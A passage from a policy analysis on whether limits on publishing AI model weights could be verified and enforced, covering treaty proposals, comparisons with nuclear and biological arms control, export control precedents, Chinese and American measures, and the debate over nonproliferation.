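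Harack and colleagues favour equipment outside the chip because states could build it from simpler parts and inspect it together. New security features inside chips would take years to spread, and a rival could not fully examine a finished chip without destroying it. As of November 2025, the MIRI team that drafted a treaty knew of no significant progress on such features and still expected them to take two to five years. All these estimates come from people who want verification to succeed, and nobody has tried the complete system at scale.

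### Whether MIRI's treaty would stop publication

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold, and require approval for those above 10^22. Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, and American and Chinese inspectors would check training runs. The treaty has no article banning the publication of weights.

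The treaty would still prevent the release of models that its limits kept developers from training, but developers could publish models trained within those limits. Scher and colleagues accept that it is not feasible to stop people from using models that are already public. They would instead forbid further training of older models if that training used more than 10^23 FLOP. The four-chip fine-tune in the example uses a hundredth of that compute, so it would be legal.

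A limit on release alone would let developers train powerful models as long as they kept the weights private, so a large training run would not be a breach. The inspections would produce a list of restricted models, but each government would still have to trust the others to guard them. States that wanted more certainty would be inclined to limit training itself, which would require far more of the countries that lead in AI.

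### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors keep accounts of the material. They take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they measure. The quantities matter because a bomb needs a certain amount of material, and the agency's working figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Seals, cameras and inspections protect the accounts. Scher and colleagues report more than 700 facilities under monitoring, 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

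The strongest reason to use this model is that states have let foreigners inspect valuable commercial plants under it for decades. Inspection and intelligence can also support each other, as when information from member states led the agency to demand a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium.

Checking a stockpile can reveal that 8 kilograms of plutonium have been stolen, but it can't reveal that a model's weights have been copied, because the original is unchanged and every seal on it may be intact. Weights are also harder to intercept because they take up so little space. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors outside former missile factories checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile, whereas the weights of a leading model fit on a portable drive.

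Chips are a closer match to fissile material. They are physical, a few companies make them, and a large training run needs thousands of them. But they emit no radiation, have millions of legitimate uses and look like other computers from a distance. Counting chips gives some evidence of who can train a model or run it for many users, but very little evidence of who has a copy.

Gomes reaches a similar conclusion by comparing open weights to encryption rather than centrifuges. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption software and failed, largely because people could copy the code. Gomes expects limits on distribution to fail in the same way and to push users towards suppliers that nobody oversees, and therefore argues that governments should put controls in the hardware. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly to a licensing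 body. The most capable models would run only on approved machines.

The comparison with encryption is persuasive about copying models but less so about producing them. A few programmers could write strong encryption in the 1990s, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which gives governments a point of control they never had over encryption. Gomes's evidence that restrictions push activity out of sight is also indirect. No government has yet tried a broad ban on publishing weights, so the evidence comes mostly from chip smuggling and from employees using forbidden AI tools at work.

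The rule about approved machines comes closest to dealing with secret transfers, because a stolen copy would be useless on other machines. It would work only if the weights never left the protected hardware in readable form. Older chips without the controls would run any readable copy, and Gomes accepts that these chips will stay in use for years.

### The comparison with biological weapons

Model weights are more like microbes than like plutonium. Someone can take a tiny sample of a microbe, leave the original in place, and grow a dangerous stock with equipment that also has peaceful uses. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspection system.

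The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military cause only in 1992. Outside governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, beginning in 1989. A government can evidently maintain a false account of a leak for years, and informants can reveal violations that other methods miss.

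States spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies and armed forces would probably raise the same objections to inspections of their data centres. The convention's supporters can reply that it made biological weapons illegitimate even without inspectors, and that few states now admit to wanting them. It is harder to imagine a treaty making open weights illegitimate, because many governments and companies value them and publish them with pride.

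Biosecurity specialists have since put more effort into controlling a physical step, the manufacture of synthetic DNA. Someone who knows a virus's genetic sequence still needs the DNA to be made before they can make the virus, so many companies that make synthetic DNA compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. But some suppliers don't screen orders, and laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site.

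The nearest equivalent for AI is access to enough chips to run a large model, which fits Gomes's case for controls on hardware. But a DNA company can read the sequence before it fills the order, while a chip seller doesn't know which model the buyer will run.

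## Could a limit be enforced across borders?

Once someone has published restricted weights, a government can act only against people, companies and equipment within its reach, and it depends on other governments for the rest. Governments already restrict many sensitive technologies together through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members have twice tried to control computer code that anyone can publish.

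### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe. China is not a member. Members agree on lists of weapons and "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military uses, and each member applies its own export controls to them. The WTO describes the decisions as consensus-based and politically binding, so no court can enforce them. The founding text, reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), makes each decision to allow or refuse a transfer the "sole responsibility" of the member concerned. Members notify one another of certain sales and refusals, but nobody inspects the members and there is no penalty for ignoring the lists.

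The Wassenaar Arrangement adds items to its export control lists by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any new entry. Members have struggled to agree on additions since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several others introduced matching controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement.

The lists also exempt published material. The version that Global Affairs Canada applies does not control technology "in the public domain" or basic scientific research. Wassenaar defines the public domain as anything available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright alone does not count as a restriction, so most open-weight models would qualify for the exemption.

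### What happened with encryption and hacking tools

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, which placed it under export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export controls did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the program from it.

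The controls did slow down companies. American browser makers shipped weakened encryption abroad for years, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it. In January 2000 the government largely gave up and let people publish encryption source code if they emailed officials a copy or a link. China's draft would similarly give developers of open models an automatic licence, which would let the government learn what they release without stopping it.

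In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added controls on "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. The wording also covered tools and knowledge that security researchers exchange when they report flaws. Researchers and companies objected when the United States proposed its version in 2015, and HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty. In December 2017 the members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The controls did have some effect on spyware companies. In 2016 Italy used them to revoke the general export licence of Hacking Team, a firm in Milan.

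Governments could enforce export law against Hacking Team because the firm had customers, contracts and an office. Export law worked badly on things that people share freely, and open weights are shared freely too.

To cover open weights, Wassenaar's members would have to list them and state that publication does not release them from control. Encryption is a partial precedent. Privacy International's *Open-source software* explains that encryption on general sale does not get the usual exemption for mass-market software and has to meet extra conditions. But the members left public-domain encryption exempt, so they have never removed the exemption for published material, as a limit on weights would require. They would also have to treat posting weights online as an export to every country, because the publisher cannot know who will download them. Russia could block these changes, and they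 would not bind China. A direct agreement between the United States and China, which other countries could join, looks easier.

### Stopping a release at home

Before weights are released, a government has to control only its own developers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. Since 16 October 2026, Beijing has also had a procedure it could use to do so.

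The interim rule from the Ministry of Commerce requires companies to register before exporting any technology in the draft catalogue, including exports already under way, until the final catalogue takes effect. It covers sales of technology, licences for use abroad and foreign takeovers of the owner, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. These requirements suit a contract with one foreign customer much better than a file that anyone can download. Exporters decide for themselves whether the rule applies to them, according to ministry answers published by the business news outlet Yicai (2026).

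The first reported registrations, by DeepSeek and MiniMax, came six days after the announcement. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes Yuyuan Tantian as saying that both had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". That wording suggests a permission that officials could refuse, although the ministry's announcement describes only registration. MiniMax's registration covers some recently released models and some still to come, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Abroad* (Cailian Press, 2026). If one registration can cover unreleased models, officials may not be examining each model before its release.

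Moonshot is a better test. In early November it posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the draft's threshold of 2 trillion. Neither Moonshot nor the ministry appears to have said publicly whether the company registered, so outsiders can't tell whether it complied. A foreign government relying on China to enforce a limit would want a public register, or at least a confidential one it could consult.

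In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can act against a company on its own territory. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It restored access on 1 July. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) calls the controls "unprecedented", and lawyers dispute whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

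The order worked because Anthropic held the only authorised copies and could switch them off. If Anthropic had published the weights a week earlier, the same order would have shut down Anthropic's own service but left every downloaded copy running. The department also could not have expected Moonshot to obey such an order.

The order also led to a wider system of government review that other countries cannot observe. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that the administration had not published its framework, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, other parties to an international limit could not test American models before release.

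### Acting after the weights are out

Governments cannot recall published weights, but they can make them harder to find and use. The most obvious targets are download sites. The United States could order Hugging Face, an American company, to take down a model within hours. Alibaba, which runs a similar site in China called ModelScope, would presumably ignore the order, and torrents work without a download site. A site can recognise an exact copy of a model by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

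Governments have more control over the running of very large models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, according to *Moonshot's 2.8-Trillion-Parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro Opens Its Weights* (Wen Zhou, 2026), and even a compressed copy is far too big for a single consumer graphics card. The table shows how many 80-gigabyte chips it would take to hold various models at 4 bits per parameter, and what those chips would cost at the $31,000 each used by MIRI's researchers.

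| Model | Parameters | File size | Chips | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LLaMA | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | None, a laptop is enough | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 203 GB | 3 | $93,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 10 | $310,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 18 | $560,000 |

These are minimums. At 16 bits, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 70 chips costing about $2.2 million, which fits Webster's remark that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

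Few criminals would buy such equipment, but they could rent it. Three servers with eight chips each, at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, would cost about $1,700 a day. A cloud provider could refuse customers who will not identify themselves, and a law could bar it from running particular models. The provider would still have trouble telling which model a customer was running without looking inside the customer's machines, and businesses pay for the assurance that it will not look.

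A patient attacker could avoid AI chips entirely. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or 52 gigabytes of data at 4 bits. A server with enough ordinary memory, reading 450 gigabytes a second, could therefore write at most about nine tokens a second:

450 ÷ 52 ≈ 8.7 tokens per second

An attack that needed 10 million tokens of output would take about two weeks at that speed. Controls on chips and cloud computing could slow this attacker and make large campaigns impractical, but they could not prevent an individual attempt. They would have almost no effect on the use of a small model on a laptop.

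Restricting chip supply is the slowest of these measures and the one governments have used most. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the American rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, even if the data centres are outside China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. To enforce a limit on weights, governments would have to check which models a data centre runs, which is much harder than checking whom it serves, as this rule requires.

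### The American fight over Chinese models

Between July and November 2026, Americans debated using some of these measures against Chinese open models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that the debate also covered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The industry wrote its letter defending open weights partly in response to such ideas.

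Liability would quickly deter banks, hospitals and cloud companies, because they have assets to lose and lawyers to warn them. It would have little effect on a criminal group, which is already breaking the law. The first users to give up a banned model would therefore be the least worrying ones, including defenders such as Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in last summer.

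Sanctions have a discouraging precedent. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. GitHub removed the code, but a professor at Johns Hopkins University soon posted a copy. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that nobody owned or controlled the program's self-running parts, so they were not property the Treasury had the power to block. The Treasury could more easily sanction Moonshot, a company with property and customers, than a file. That might deter another release, but it would do little about weights that are already public.

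Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that do not achieve their aims and relying on the firms that provide access to models, which it considers often best placed to deal with misuse. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, and would do little about domestic misuse. It recommends judging models one by one. That approach is closer to the capability tests discussed earlier than to a general ban, but a government would still need the power to block the release of a particular model.

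In the United States, that power would face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. During the encryption dispute, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, finding that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little recourse. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide.

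Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code, which programmers write for other people to read. Nobody writes the numbers in a model, and people can read little in them directly. But a court could still see publishing them as communication, because developers choose what a model learns and researchers study its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Deadlines for officials and prompt review by a judge would answer some of the objections in Bernstein's case. A treaty would not avoid the problem, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that treaties cannot override constitutional rights.

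### Whether states would enforce a limit against their own interests

A government decides whether to stop a release mainly by its effects at home, but a published model can do harm anywhere. Suppose a release would bring its home country benefits worth 10 and cause harm worth 30 worldwide, a fifth of it at home. The country gains 10 and loses 6, so it has a reason to allow the release even though the world loses overall. This problem affects any agreement that leaves enforcement to the developer's own government.

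China benefits a lot from open releases. Webster points out that DeepSeek showed China was less far behind than people thought, and that Alibaba's Qwen models put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. Open releases also help Chinese startups attract investors and staff. Cheap open models undercut American companies' prices, which may appeal to a government under American chip controls. Those controls leave Chinese startups with too few chips to both train new models and serve every customer, and publishing the weights lets customers run the models on their own chips. An American offer to relax the chip controls in return for a limit on releases might therefore be worth something to Beijing, although the November rule moved in the opposite direction.

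Beijing also has reasons to hold models back. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called both for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a crackdown, since the state already watches the internet closely, but thinks a cyber threat to China could. The draft catalogue fits that view. It would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. The ministry's spokesperson gave a reason that an American official could also have given, telling Xie and Huang that such tools could endanger humanity's common security if non-state groups obtained them.

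Open weights let countries without leading models of their own run a capable model in their own data centres without a foreign company's permission. Washington's June order made that more attractive, because Anthropic's customers in allied countries lost two models for nearly three weeks as a result. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) raises digital sovereignty as one of the questions about any ban, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* also discusses it. These countries would have little reason to police download sites for the benefit of the countries that train the models. In return for doing so, they would probably want guaranteed access to hosted models, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised members without weapons help with civilian nuclear energy. China has begun to offer something similar in its draft, which promises easier technology exports to fellow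 members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China promotes.

The dialogue and incident channel that came out of Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in September 2026 include no limit on releasing weights. If restricted weights leaked, the government responsible could use the channel to warn the other before suspicion set in, but the channel gives neither government a way to make the other stop a release.

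### The dispute over nonproliferation

Apart from these practical difficulties, people disagree about whether governments should try to keep powerful AI in few hands at all. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They point out that hostile powers have cooperated to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, because terrorists threatened all of them. They want states to track AI chips as they track fissile material, and developers to guard the weights of dangerous models. They would deter a rival state from seizing a dominant lead in AI by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres. Sabotage could interrupt a training run, but it would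 be pointless once the weights were public.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count bans on open weights among nonproliferation measures, which they consider brittle. As training gets cheaper, more groups can build a given model, and stopping all of them would take extraordinary international coordination. The restrictions also concentrate AI in a few companies, so a failure at one affects everyone who depends on it. They would focus on resilience, meaning defences that work whoever has the model, such as finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can use them.

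On hacking, the evidence from 2026 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Open models have been matching earlier closed ones within months, so a country could not rely for long on attackers lacking a capable model. But their approach requires time to repair software, and a limit that held for even six months would provide some. Limiting releases and repairing software conflict mainly when the limits also keep capable models from the people doing the repairs.

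Hendrycks and his co-authors have a stronger case in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching a browser, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people. But a specialised biological model can be small enough to run on a few chips, or even one, so governments would have little control over it after release.
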